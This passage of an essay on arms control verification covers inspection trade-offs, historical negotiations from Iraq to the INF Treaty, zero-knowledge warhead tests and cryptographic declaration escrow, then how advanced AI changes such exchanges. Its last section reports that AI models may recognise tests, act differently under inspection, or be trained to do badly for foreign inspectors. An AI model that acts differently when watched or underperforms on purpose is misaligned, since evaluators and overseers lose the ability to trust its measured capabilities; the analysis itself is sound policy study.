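The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. B pays k for a secret attempt to arm, which succeeds in a given round with probability λ (lambda), and the new weapon is worth G more to B than the punishment B would otherwise face. On the left, S is the total the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, which A can pass to B as a reward for compliance. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, since A then sees the weapon, or if the attempt fails and A detects it, which has probability τ (tau). The weight B gives to the next round is δ (delta).

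If inspections revealed only cheating, a deal would therefore always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. In the simplified version, a state that stood to gain 1,000 by cheating would need a p of about 0.94. Inspectors with the right to go anywhere could achieve that, and B would have no reason to keep them out.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what inspectors have to look for and what else is nearby. A ban on producing bomb material is fairly easy to monitor because the plants are large and few. A ban on turning that material into weapons would require visits to many military bases, where the work could pass for ordinary explosives testing. A limit of zero weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, since a few hidden weapons matter more when nobody else has any. A secretive state also risks more than an open one, because inspectors may find corruption,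 poor equipment or disloyal officers as well as weapons.

The Baruch plan of 1946 is close to the worst case, because it would have allowed no atomic weapons and sent inspectors across a closed country. The model fits Brazil less well. Brazil rejected Argentina's proposal for mutual inspections in 1985, although the trade-off looks mild, since the plants were few and isolated and neither country expected to fight the other. It refused for another five years and then accepted under a new president, though what an Argentine inspector might see had changed little.

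### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three sets of negotiations. The first is the American effort to disarm Iraq between the Gulf War and the invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside Iraq. Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme for years, and inspectors found it only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family quarrel.

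Convincing inspections would have endangered Saddam himself. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces, where he lived and which were big enough to hide weapons work. They also wanted to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and guarded him. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons.

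The recordings are strong evidence of why Saddam resisted. Coe and Vaynman's further conclusion, that there would have been no war without the trade-off, is harder to accept. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States invaded the following March. A government that wanted Saddam gone might not have accepted any inspection as sufficient.

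The second test covers the years between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Limits on aircraft were harder to check, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors had managed to check such limits in defeated Germany, and France wanted inspections in any wider agreement.

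Britain's internal papers show that it refused because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and ministers feared that inspectors would reveal what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". They worried most about France, a friendly country that would have learned how little Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worth. American officials had a similar worry about Japan and the defences of the Philippines.

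Ministers wrote these papers for each other, so the papers are better evidence than public speeches. They show that the trade-off was a real reason for Britain's refusal. Even if Britain had accepted inspectors, agreement might not have followed, because Germany walked out of the disarmament conference in 1933 over its demand for equal treatment.

The best-designed test compares similar Cold War negotiations between the same two states. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but the SALT talks succeeded once satellites could be used to count silos. Talks on intermediate-range missiles failed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987 with less intrusive inspections. Officials had recognised the problem from the start. A 1951 CIA report advised limiting inspections to protect American secrets, even though it identified no other way to be sure that the Soviets were complying.

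The weak point is how Coe and Vaynman decide whether a trade-off was severe. They mostly rely on what officials said at the time, and an official who opposes a treaty for other reasons can always say that inspectors would be spies. In the missile case, Gorbachev also came to power between the two rounds, so the new inspection rules were not the only change. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending the trade-off caused.

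### When peaceful and military uses look alike

The model does not specify which weapons will have a severe trade-off. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, try to predict this from two features of the technology.

One relevant feature of a technology is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military use from its civilian use. This depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military versions need separate development, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert a civilian version. The harder the distinction, the more monitoring a deal needs. The other feature is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector may learn about many other products and weapons at a drone factory, but learns mostly about uranium at a uranium plant.

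Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Because some of these technologies changed category over time, the classification has 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles after 1970. Few obstacles to a deal | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Inspections are risky, but states need fewer of them |
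| **Military use hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States need intrusive inspections but can often tolerate them | 5 episodes, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. Deals almost always fail |

"Dual Use Deception" describes a "dead zone" for arms control, made up of technologies that are widely used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy and whose military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. It predicts that AI will fall into this zone. The only agreement it identifies there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Where technologies were just as widely used but their military uses were easier to identify, eight agreements relied entirely on each side's own intelligence, and others restricted inspectors to particular places. For example, the Korean armistice allowed inspectors to count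 weapons only at named ports of entry.

Space technology is a useful test because it moved from one category to another. In the 1960s satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from possible weapons, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections. By the late 1970s satellites had many uses, and a spacecraft that could dock with one to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk" by disclosing information.

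Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between the United States and the Soviet Union failed between 1978 and 1989. The two governments signed SALT II and the INF Treaty during the same years, so bad relations can't be the whole explanation. This contrast is probably the strongest evidence that technology matters in its own right. However, the Reagan administration was planning missile defences, and a ban might have restricted their testing, so its complaints about verification may have been partly an excuse.

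Vaynman and Volpe also reinterpret the success of SALT. An American intelligence estimate of 1962 reported that analysts had already found the main Soviet space launch sites. But analysts struggled to tell civilian rockets from military ones, because both used the same boosters and launch facilities. By 1971 the military missiles were in silos and the civilian rockets had grown larger, so analysts could easily separate them. On this account the missiles became easier to recognise, and better satellites mattered less than Vaynman had suggested with Coe three years earlier. The satellites and the missiles changed in the same few years, so it is hard to tell from one pair of negotiations which change mattered more.

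The classification has other limits. Vaynman and Volpe assigned the categories themselves, already knowing the outcomes, though they published their criteria. Only two episodes fall in the most favourable category. In several other cases, such as hypersonic vehicles, they concede that the outcome neither supports nor contradicts their theory.

The dispute over visits to Russian and Western biological sites in the 1990s fits the theory closely, because weapons equipment looked much like civilian equipment and a large industry had trade secrets to protect. Under the theory, nuclear warheads should have been much easier to disclose, because they have no civilian counterpart and only a few military uses. Yet in 1995 Russia broke off talks on exchanging only warhead totals. The secrecy of the bases where Russia stored the warheads may have been part of the reason, but that secrecy depends more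 on the country and the site than on the technology.

### Revealing a weapon that depends on secrecy

All these theories concern agreements. A government also has to decide whether to reveal a capability that works only while it is secret. Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal such a capability. Green and Long disagree when the states are rivals in a long peacetime competition. They ask whether the rival could counter the capability and whether its owner could replace it.

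Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret way of tracking submarines would be worth 100 in a war and that the chance of war is 10%, so the secret has an expected value of 10. Suppose also that revealing it would bring a political gain of 3, perhaps by making the rival more cautious. If the rival has a 90% chance of countering the method and the owner has no substitute, the expected loss from revealing it is 9, so the owner should stay silent. If the rival has only a 40% chance and the owner has an even chance of finding a replacement, the expected loss falls to 2, and revealing it is better. But if the chance of war rises to 50%, that loss rises to 10, and silence is better again. A state might therefore reveal a capability in peacetime that it would keep secret in a crisis.

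Secrecy also has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Holmes points out that crews who can't practise with a secret weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly. Green and Long describe American war games in which most players lack clearance for secret programmes and have to trust that they work. One organiser called this "magic pixie dust". Commanders who train this way will be poorly prepared to use the actual capabilities.

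The American deception about how stealth worked may have succeeded for a while. In 1988 the CIA reported that Soviet knowledge of stealth might be helping Moscow to focus its research, but that it had no evidence of a Soviet system to defeat stealth. The CIA could have missed one. Such deception is of limited use in a reciprocal exchange, since a rival that discovers it will trust the next disclosure less.

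Britain's attempt to hide Ultra from Moscow in 1941 fits the rule closely, since Germany could easily have countered Ultra by changing its ciphers and Britain had no comparable source to fall back on. But the information was going to the Soviet Union, an ally, and not to Germany, the state that might have responded.

The atomic bomb doesn't fit the theory that states conceal capabilities to stop rivals from countering them. No country in 1945 had a defence against the bomb, so the Americans had little to fear from countermeasures if they told Stalin what it was. Churchill worried that Stalin would then ask how to make one. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this kind of danger, that a technology will spread after its owner reveals it, in *Correspondence*, an exchange of letters with Green and Long. A state may have good reason to conceal a weapon that a rival is more likely to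 copy than to counter, even if the weapon would work just as well once revealed.

### Politics and leaders

An older view is that agreements depend mostly on who governs and what their domestic opponents will allow. *The Ratification Premium* (2018) examines whether hawkish leaders are better placed than doves to get arms control treaties ratified, and finds some evidence that they are. For example, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, while Reagan, who had called the Soviet Union an evil empire, got the INF Treaty through the Senate within six months of signing it. But the difference may also reflect their circumstances, since Carter faced the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and Reagan was negotiating with Gorbachev.

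Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult only because the trade-off is severe. In their account, each side's hawks keep objecting because the other side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy them. The dispute over measuring nuclear tests suggests otherwise, since some officials in Washington still preferred a method that would be useless for policing a complete ban even after Moscow allowed American seismometers near its test site in 1986.

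In her later book *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman gives politics a larger role. She argues that political upheaval in a rival state makes agreements more likely, even if nobody knows whether the new leaders will be better or worse. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. A state that is sure its rival will cheat will not sign an agreement. When new leaders or unrest make it less sure, it may take a risk on an agreement with strict monitoring. Two states that have relied on an informal understanding hedge against the same kind of doubt by putting the understanding in writing and adding some light reporting.

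The reasoning behind the risky agreements does not depend on trust. Suppose a state gains 30 from a deal if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 10 with strict inspections, because it finds out early, and 60 without them. A state that thinks its rival is 90% likely to cheat expects to lose 6 even with inspections, so it stays out. If a change of government lowers that estimate to 60%, the state still thinks the rival will probably cheat, but it now expects to gain 6 from a deal with inspections. Without inspections, it would expect to lose 24.

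Vaynman's main example is the INF Treaty. On 10 September 1987 Reagan's advisers met him in Miami and argued about how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been writing memos about Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. She thinks these doubts probably helped the treaty along. But the same treaty is also a main example for the trade-off theory. Gorbachev, the scandal in Washington and the new inspection rules all arrived within about two years, so the treaty can't show which was decisive.

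Her theory also concerns averages, so it is little help in predicting when a particular pair of rivals will reach an agreement. Any pair is likely to see a new leader or serious unrest every few years, usually with no agreement afterward. The theory is even less help in predicting whether a government will be honest after it signs. The Soviet Union signed the chemical weapons memorandum in 1989, during the greatest upheaval in its recent history, and left its newest nerve agents out of its declaration.

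Politics explains what the trade-off could not about Brazil, because Collor was in a stronger position than Sarney to impose inspections on the generals. This supports the older view, that the outcome depends on leaders, more than it supports Vaynman's version, because Argentina had long wanted inspections and did not need new doubts about Brazil to persuade it.

India and Pakistan continued to exchange their lists even after Pakistan's army overthrew its elected government in 1999. If leaders and the state of relations decided everything, the exchange should have ended long ago. The trade-off better explains why it continued, because the lists reveal so little that even a hostile new leader has had little to gain by ending it.

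## Proving a claim about a weapon without revealing its design

At Votkinsk, American inspectors could tell a permitted missile from a banned one by measuring a single stage through a closed canister. A nuclear warhead is harder to check, because a measurement that identifies it also depends on the materials inside and how they fit together, which is what its owner most wants to hide. A rival could use this information to improve its defences, and a third country could use it to build a bomb. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) also mentions that many people argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to disclose it. Since the late 1980s, physicists and cryptographers have looked for technical ways to ease this trade-off between transparency and security.

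### A Soviet warhead on the Black Sea

On 5 July 1989, off Yalta, the Soviet navy let American scientists place a radiation detector on a launcher holding a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the cruiser *Slava*. Thomas Cochran led the American team. He worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, the group that had set up seismic stations in Kazakhstan. Cochran later wrote in *The Black Sea Experiment* (2011) that the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory objected strenuously and that Gorbachev overruled him. The US government also opposed the experiment. According to Cochran's *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start* (1989), the US Navy feared that Soviet inspectors would ask to visit American ships in return.

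The detector recorded gamma rays, whose energies show which materials emitted them. A KGB officer stood over the Americans to enforce a ten-minute limit, but they also recorded during setup and calibration, and left with about 24 minutes of data. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports that the data showed uranium-235 and plutonium-239. This was strong evidence of a warhead, because common materials contain only minute amounts of either. The data also showed signs of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, so the Americans learned that the Soviets had enriched uranium recovered from reactor fuel.

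Experts dispute how much the reading revealed about the design. Fetter and colleagues found that many different model warheads, containing three to six kilograms of plutonium, fitted the data. They concluded that a short measurement from a few positions reveals no sensitive details. Russian weapons laboratories later disagreed. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, started from a library of American designs and looked for the design that best fitted the Soviet data. Cochran heard that they had identified a two-stage weapon, though he doubted that this harmed Soviet security.

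A weapons designer could therefore learn more than a university physicist from the same 24 minutes. An owner can't know exactly what its rival already knows, so it can't be sure that any raw reading is safe to share. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) proposes measuring a leak by how much it adds to what the inspector already knew. It also says that fear of leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

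A Soviet team detected the warhead from much farther away, at about 70 metres, using neutron detectors on helicopters. Some months later Cochran heard in Moscow that the Soviets had been using the same system to spy on American ships, and that it could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one. But scientists from both countries agreed that a shielded warhead would be extremely hard to detect.

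Fetter and colleagues thought the remaining worry about design had a simple remedy, an instrument that would record only a few narrow energy bands the two governments had agreed on. Cochran suggested an instrument that would report only whether particular gamma rays were present.

### Information barriers

An information barrier applies this idea using electronics in a sealed box. A detector measures the warhead, the electronics analyse the reading, and the inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

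The two governments first have to agree what counts as a pass. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes two approaches. In the first, the box checks a few general attributes, such as whether the object contains more than a certain amount of plutonium. This had been the preferred method until then, particularly because it can avoid the use of classified objects. But the two sides may struggle to agree on meaningful attributes, and once they do, the owner knows exactly how to cheat. If the agreed minimum were two kilograms and the real weapon contained four, the owner could submit half the plutonium and keep the rest. In the second approach, the box compares the object with a template, a detailed measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A template makes it much harder to hold material back,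 but somebody has to store the secret measurement.

Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on the attribute method from 1996 to 2002 through the Trilateral Initiative. Their tests would have confirmed that a container held plutonium, that it held at least a minimum mass, and that the mix of isotopes fell within agreed limits. American laboratories demonstrated such equipment to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, but the initiative ended without Russia or the United States placing any weapons material under inspection. Britain and Norway later developed an information barrier together.

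The main difficulty is that both rivals have to trust the same box. Its owner must be sure that it doesn't store or transmit the reading, and the inspector must be sure that the green light responds to the warhead and not to a hidden switch. Even if they build the box together, it will probably stay with the owner between inspections, and the owner could tamper with it then. Taking it apart may not reveal the tampering. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a modern chip can have millions of components about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to check. Some researchers have proposed using 1980s computers, whose simpler chips are easier to examine.

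New START largely avoided this problem. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that the treaty's inspectors could rely on limited checks of their equipment because secrecy had already limited the measurements.

### A measurement that nobody takes

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Glaser and colleagues illustrate it with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same secret number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that every pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the two totals match, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob can't work out how many marbles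 came from a bag because he doesn't know how many were already in the bucket.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) applies the idea to warheads. A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. Denser parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an X-ray-like picture of the inside. To prevent this, the owner secretly exposes each detector to neutrons beforehand, giving it a starting count that exactly offsets the neutrons the warhead will block.

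Suppose a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way, and a genuine warhead lets 300 through. The owner preloads the detector with 700 counts, so after the test the inspector reads 1,000, the total both sides agreed on in advance. A fake that lets 500 through would bring the total to 1,200.

| Object in the beam | Secret preload | Added in the test | Inspector reads |
|---|---|---|---|
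| Genuine warhead | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Fake | 700 | 500 | 1,200 |
| Fake, with a preload made for it | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Genuine warhead, with the fake's preload | 500 | 300 | 800 |

Neutron counts vary at random, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected count, or 32 for an expected count of 1,000. A reading of 1,200 is about six standard deviations too high, and a genuine warhead would produce a reading that high less than once in a billion tests. A better fake that let 320 neutrons through would give 1,020 and probably pass. The inspector could catch it by asking for a test a hundred times longer. The expected count would then be 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 316, and the fake would give 102,000, which is again about six standard deviations too high.

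The random variation in the total count must also reveal nothing about the warhead. If the owner could set the preload to exactly 700 every time, only the 300 neutrons from the test would vary, with a standard deviation of about 17. An inspector who saw many results could infer the 300 from that spread. A preload made with real neutrons has its own random variation, so the total varies just as it would with no warhead present.

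The third row of the table shows how the owner might cheat, by preparing a false preload for a fake. The inspector counters this by choosing at the last minute which preload goes with which object. If there is one fake and one genuine reference warhead, the owner has an even chance of cheating undetected once, but only 1 chance in 32 of doing so five times. When the preloads are matched with the wrong objects, the readings also reveal something about the real warhead, which gives the owner another reason not to cheat.

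### The reference warhead and other assumptions

The method proves only that two objects match. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, notes that the objects the owner submits could all match and still be no different from empty containers. At least one therefore has to be a warhead that the inspector already trusts. The inspector might choose it from a missile in service, assuming that no country would rely on fakes to deter an attack. Somebody then has to guard it between inspections so that the owner can't replace it, and it has to be present at every test. The inspector would presumably also need a separate reference warhead for each type.

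Secrecy depends on the test working properly. In the invented example, if the neutron machine failed to switch on, the inspector would read 700 and could subtract it from 1,000 to learn the secret 300. If a warhead were a few millimetres out of place, faint outlines of it could show up, and errors too small to notice in one test might add up over many. Cryptographers deal with occasional failures by repeating a test thousands of times, but a single test of a warhead could take hours.

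Glaser and Goldston (2015), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest photographing the detectors on film, leaving the film undeveloped, and then letting the warhead's owner look at the detectors before the inspector does. If the owner found nothing sensitive, the inspector could read the detectors and develop the film to confirm that the owner hadn't altered them. This would protect the owner from accidentally revealing sensitive information, but if the owner kept refusing to release the results, the inspector couldn't tell an accident from a failed attempt to cheat.

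### Experiments up to 2026

The 2014 proposal rested on computer simulations, in which the method could detect the removal of about half a kilogram of tungsten from a test object. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of a simple physical version. Its detectors had no electronics to tamper with, because they recorded neutrons as visible bubbles formed from tiny boiling droplets. The "warhead" was a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. Seven detectors compared it with an identical pattern and four altered ones, using about 1,200 bubbles per detector. The identical pattern passed without revealing its layout, and the detectors could pick out patterns that differed significantly. But the team tested the objects from only one direction and with neutrons of one energy.

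They also calculated the owner's chances in a larger inspection. Suppose nine of ten objects are fakes, each with a false preload to match, and the tenth is the reference. The one honest preload has a 1 in 10 chance of ending up with the reference, in which case everything passes. If it doesn't, suppose the test still misses the mismatch 10% of the time. The owner gets away with it in

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19,

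or 19% of inspections. If the inspector repeats the whole test independently, the chance falls to about 4%.

Researchers at MIT have developed a different method, which relies on each isotope absorbing neutrons of particular energies. Slower neutrons take longer to reach a detector, so uranium-235 causes a drop in the count at a predictable moment. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed by experiment that the method could work. To hide the warhead's exact contents, the owner puts a foil in the beam and keeps its composition secret, so the inspector sees only the combined effect of foil and warhead. The same foil is used for the reference warhead and the tested one, so identical warheads should still give matching readings.

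Kowitt and colleagues have since combined this method with an information barrier that contains no computer. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart, and only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons in two short periods, in only one of which uranium-235 absorbs them, and shows the total on a row of lights. The ratio between the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium used as the fake, a difference of six standard deviations.

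This makes the box much easier to trust, but the test was much less demanding than a real inspection. The samples were thin pieces of uranium, and the result uses data from only the two days when the neutron machine ran steadily. The team hasn't yet tested plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The detector, power supply and cables would need checking as well.

Kowitt and colleagues cite a 2025 study from the China Institute of Atomic Energy that builds on the same idea. They also note that no country has yet tried to prove to another, under an arms control agreement, that it has dismantled a nuclear weapon. All these methods are therefore untested where the owner has a real secret to protect and a reason to cheat.

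### Sealing a declaration and opening it slowly

A list of weapons sites poses a similar problem. Under American plans for disarming North Korea, the country would have declared all its nuclear weapons and facilities early on. If the talks had then failed, the United States would have kept a list of targets. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea commit to the whole list at the start but reveal it one entry at a time.

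The commitment relies on a hash function, a public calculation that turns any text into a short code. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code or find a second text that gives the same code. North Korea would hand over the code and keep the text secret. When it later revealed the text, the Americans could repeat the calculation and see whether the codes matched. The same method works for descriptions of missile bases and AI systems.

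The Americans could discover the contents of a short entry by guessing. If it gave only the number of warheads at a known base, they could calculate the code for every number from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matched. To prevent this, North Korea would add a long random number to each entry and reveal that number only when it opened the entry.

Philippe and colleagues divide the map of North Korea into 151,200 points about a mile apart and give each an entry, even if there is nothing there. A computer combines the codes for these entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on through 18 levels until one final code is left. North Korean diplomats could bring the final code to the talks on a piece of paper. To open an entry, they would reveal its text and random number along with 18 of the intermediate codes, which is enough for the Americans to recalculate the final code.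 The other entries would stay secret. An entry can also have layers, so that North Korea could reveal where a site is before saying what it holds.

This improves on Schelling's small instalments because a state must commit to the contents of the last instalment before it hands over the first. The state can still refuse to open more entries, but it can't change them to suit what inspectors have found.

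Inspectors can also check the list for false entries by visiting a random sample of sites. If 5% of the entries are false and inspectors check 60, the chance that all 60 are true is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Sixty checks work about as well on a list of 5,000 entries as on one of 500, and slightly better on a very short list. The share of false entries matters much more than the length of the list. If only 1% are false, 60 checks have about a 45% chance of finding one, and inspectors need about 300 to reach 95%.

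This works only if the owner can't choose which entries to open. Philippe and colleagues expect that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known. The Americans would learn little about the rest from sixty true entries that North Korea chose. A case study in the *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, uses public random numbers to make the choice. Without a treaty, a state could promise to leave some of its missile silos empty, commit to a secret list of which ones, and open randomly chosen silos for satellites to photograph.

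Sharing the code carries a small risk, because the rival can keep it for decades and wait for someone to find a weakness in the hash function. Philippe and colleagues know of no attack that has recovered the text from a code made with the functions the American standards agency recommends. They suggest combining several functions, so that each side can include one it trusts.

The more recent *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport" that tracks each weapon through coded records. A state could use digital zero-knowledge proofs to show that its records obey the treaty, for example that they add up to no more than the permitted total, without revealing any of them. But the proofs can't show that a record describes a real warhead, so somebody would still have to check some of the warheads.

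### Warheads missing from the list

A declaration can be true but incomplete. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, declares 900 and hides 100. Inspectors could open all 900 entries and test every warhead listed without finding anything wrong. Random checks don't help, because inspectors can choose only from the declared warheads. Glaser and Goldston call the search for hidden warheads very important but leave it out of their proposal.

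The escrow helps if another country already suspects a particular place. The United States could give North Korea the coordinates and ask it to open that entry. If the entry listed a weapons site, inspectors could visit it later. If the entry was empty, they would need to check the site, and a warhead there would prove that the declaration had been false from the start. North Korea couldn't claim that it had been about to disclose the site. Inspectors could also tag every declared warhead, so that any untagged one would be a violation wherever it was found. Philippe and colleagues think the risk of exposure would give North Korea good reason to declare everything.

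That risk depends on how well the other country can find a suspicious site and whether inspectors may go there before anyone moves the weapons. Warheads are small, and shielding can hide their radiation. Even a perfect test of all the chemical agent the Soviet Union declared in 1989 would not have revealed its Novichoks.

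## How advanced AI changes the exchange

A trained AI system is a file of numbers, called model weights, so an inspector who receives one could keep a copy of the whole system, whereas an inspector who measures a warhead can't take it home. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second could send that much in a little over two hours.

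Running a copy also takes far fewer chips than training the original. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. He writes that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but can then run it on a single cluster of only a few. Unlike someone who stole a missile, a thief who copied the weights could run as many copies as their chips allowed.

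A state can't easily prove that it has given up an AI system. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors could confirm that a Soviet missile was gone by watching crews destroy it. But AI developers routinely save many copies of a model on different chips during training, and Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. This makes it unsafe to hand over a system for inspection, because the owner couldn't be sure that the inspectors had deleted every copy. A state could still let foreign experts question a system while keeping it on its own computers.

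### Short secrets that age quickly

Disclosing the know-how behind an AI system can improve a rival's own systems, and that know-how can fit in a sentence. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A rival could have used that instruction on the day it heard it. Disclosing a warhead count, by contrast, helps a rival plan for war but doesn't add to its own arsenal.

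Suppose a disclosure teaches a rival with 100,000 chips a training method that cuts the necessary calculation by two-thirds. Its chips can now do the work of 300,000, so the disclosure is worth as much to it as 200,000 extra chips. Nuclear know-how could be brief too. Frisch and Peierls needed only a few pages to explain why a bomb was possible, but the Allies then had to build enormous plants to make one. The difference with AI is one of degree, but it is large, because a state that already has plenty of AI chips can use a new method almost at once.

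Information about AI also goes out of date faster. Barnett cites estimates that the compute (the amount of calculation) needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Under the INF Treaty, the two governments updated their missile data every six months. In that time, the compute needed to match an AI system would fall by about 42% at the slowest of these rates and 87% at the fastest. A rival that relied on the old figure would underestimate what the other side could do with its chips.

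Disclosures about AI capabilities go out of date faster than weapon counts, which has some advantages. A state loses less by disclosing a fact that will soon be outdated, and its rival will want an update sooner. But negotiators could easily take longer to agree on the format of a declaration than its contents would stay accurate.

### Private owners and mixed uses

The American and Soviet governments owned their warheads and could order officers to count them, but private firms hold many of the most important AI secrets. Barnett warns that a firm could train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed. A government that wants to exchange reports with a rival therefore has to get the information from its own firms first. Barnett suggests mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants.

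A firm may exaggerate its progress to investors or play it down to regulators, and either would make its government's declaration less accurate. Private ownership complicated earlier exchanges too, though to a lesser degree, as when Pfizer resisted Russian visitors in the 1990s. There are also many AI developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Most were probably far from succeeding, but an exchange between two governments would cover only the programmes in their own countries.

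Civilian and military users also use the same AI systems. A model that finds faults in a company's software can look for weaknesses in an enemy's, whereas a warhead has no civilian use. This is why Vaynman and Volpe put AI among the technologies for which arms control almost always fails. Even a safety test can expose other secrets. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers might need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to judge how well an AI system could attack it. Drones and biotechnology raise similar problems, so here too AI differs from other technologies in degree.

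### Scores that depend on the test

A weapons laboratory usually has a good idea of what its warhead will do. In the 1988 Nevada test, the two sides' measurements differed by at most 16%. An AI developer can be much less sure what its system can do, because the system's results depend on elicitation, the work of drawing out its full capabilities.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on unfamiliar puzzles. The model solves 60% of them with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. The same model solves 95% with the developer's own harness, which better manages what the model keeps in working memory.

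A government could truthfully report either figure. The lower one is better for comparing the model with others tested on the standard harness, but the higher one shows more of what the developer can do with it. A rival that heard only the lower figure would think the model failed on 40% of the puzzles, when its owner could get it to solve nearly all of them. To be fully honest, the owner would have to report its best score and explain how it got that score, which would reveal know-how. Bucknall and colleagues consider elicitation techniques particularly sensitive because a rival could use them to improve its own systems.

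Even the owner's best score is only a minimum for what the system can do, since someone may find a better harness next month. A state can therefore prove that its system can do something dangerous, but has no comparable way to prove that it can't, which is what a worried rival most wants to know. Nuclear designers have also made large mistakes. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons, roughly two and a half times the predicted yield. But that test showed how powerful the bomb was, while no single test can establish the limits of an AI system's abilities. AI therefore differs from nuclear weapons in kind, because a state can badly mislead its rival about an AI system without lying or making a measurement error.

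Another difference of kind is that an AI system may behave differently under inspection, while a warhead does not. AI models have sometimes written, in the reasoning they produce before answering, that they are probably taking a test. A system that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than in ordinary use, even if its owner never intended this. The owner could also train it to do badly when foreign inspectors question it. If inspectors later discovered that a system could do more than it had done in their tests, they might not know whether its owner had cheated.

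### What makes exchange easier

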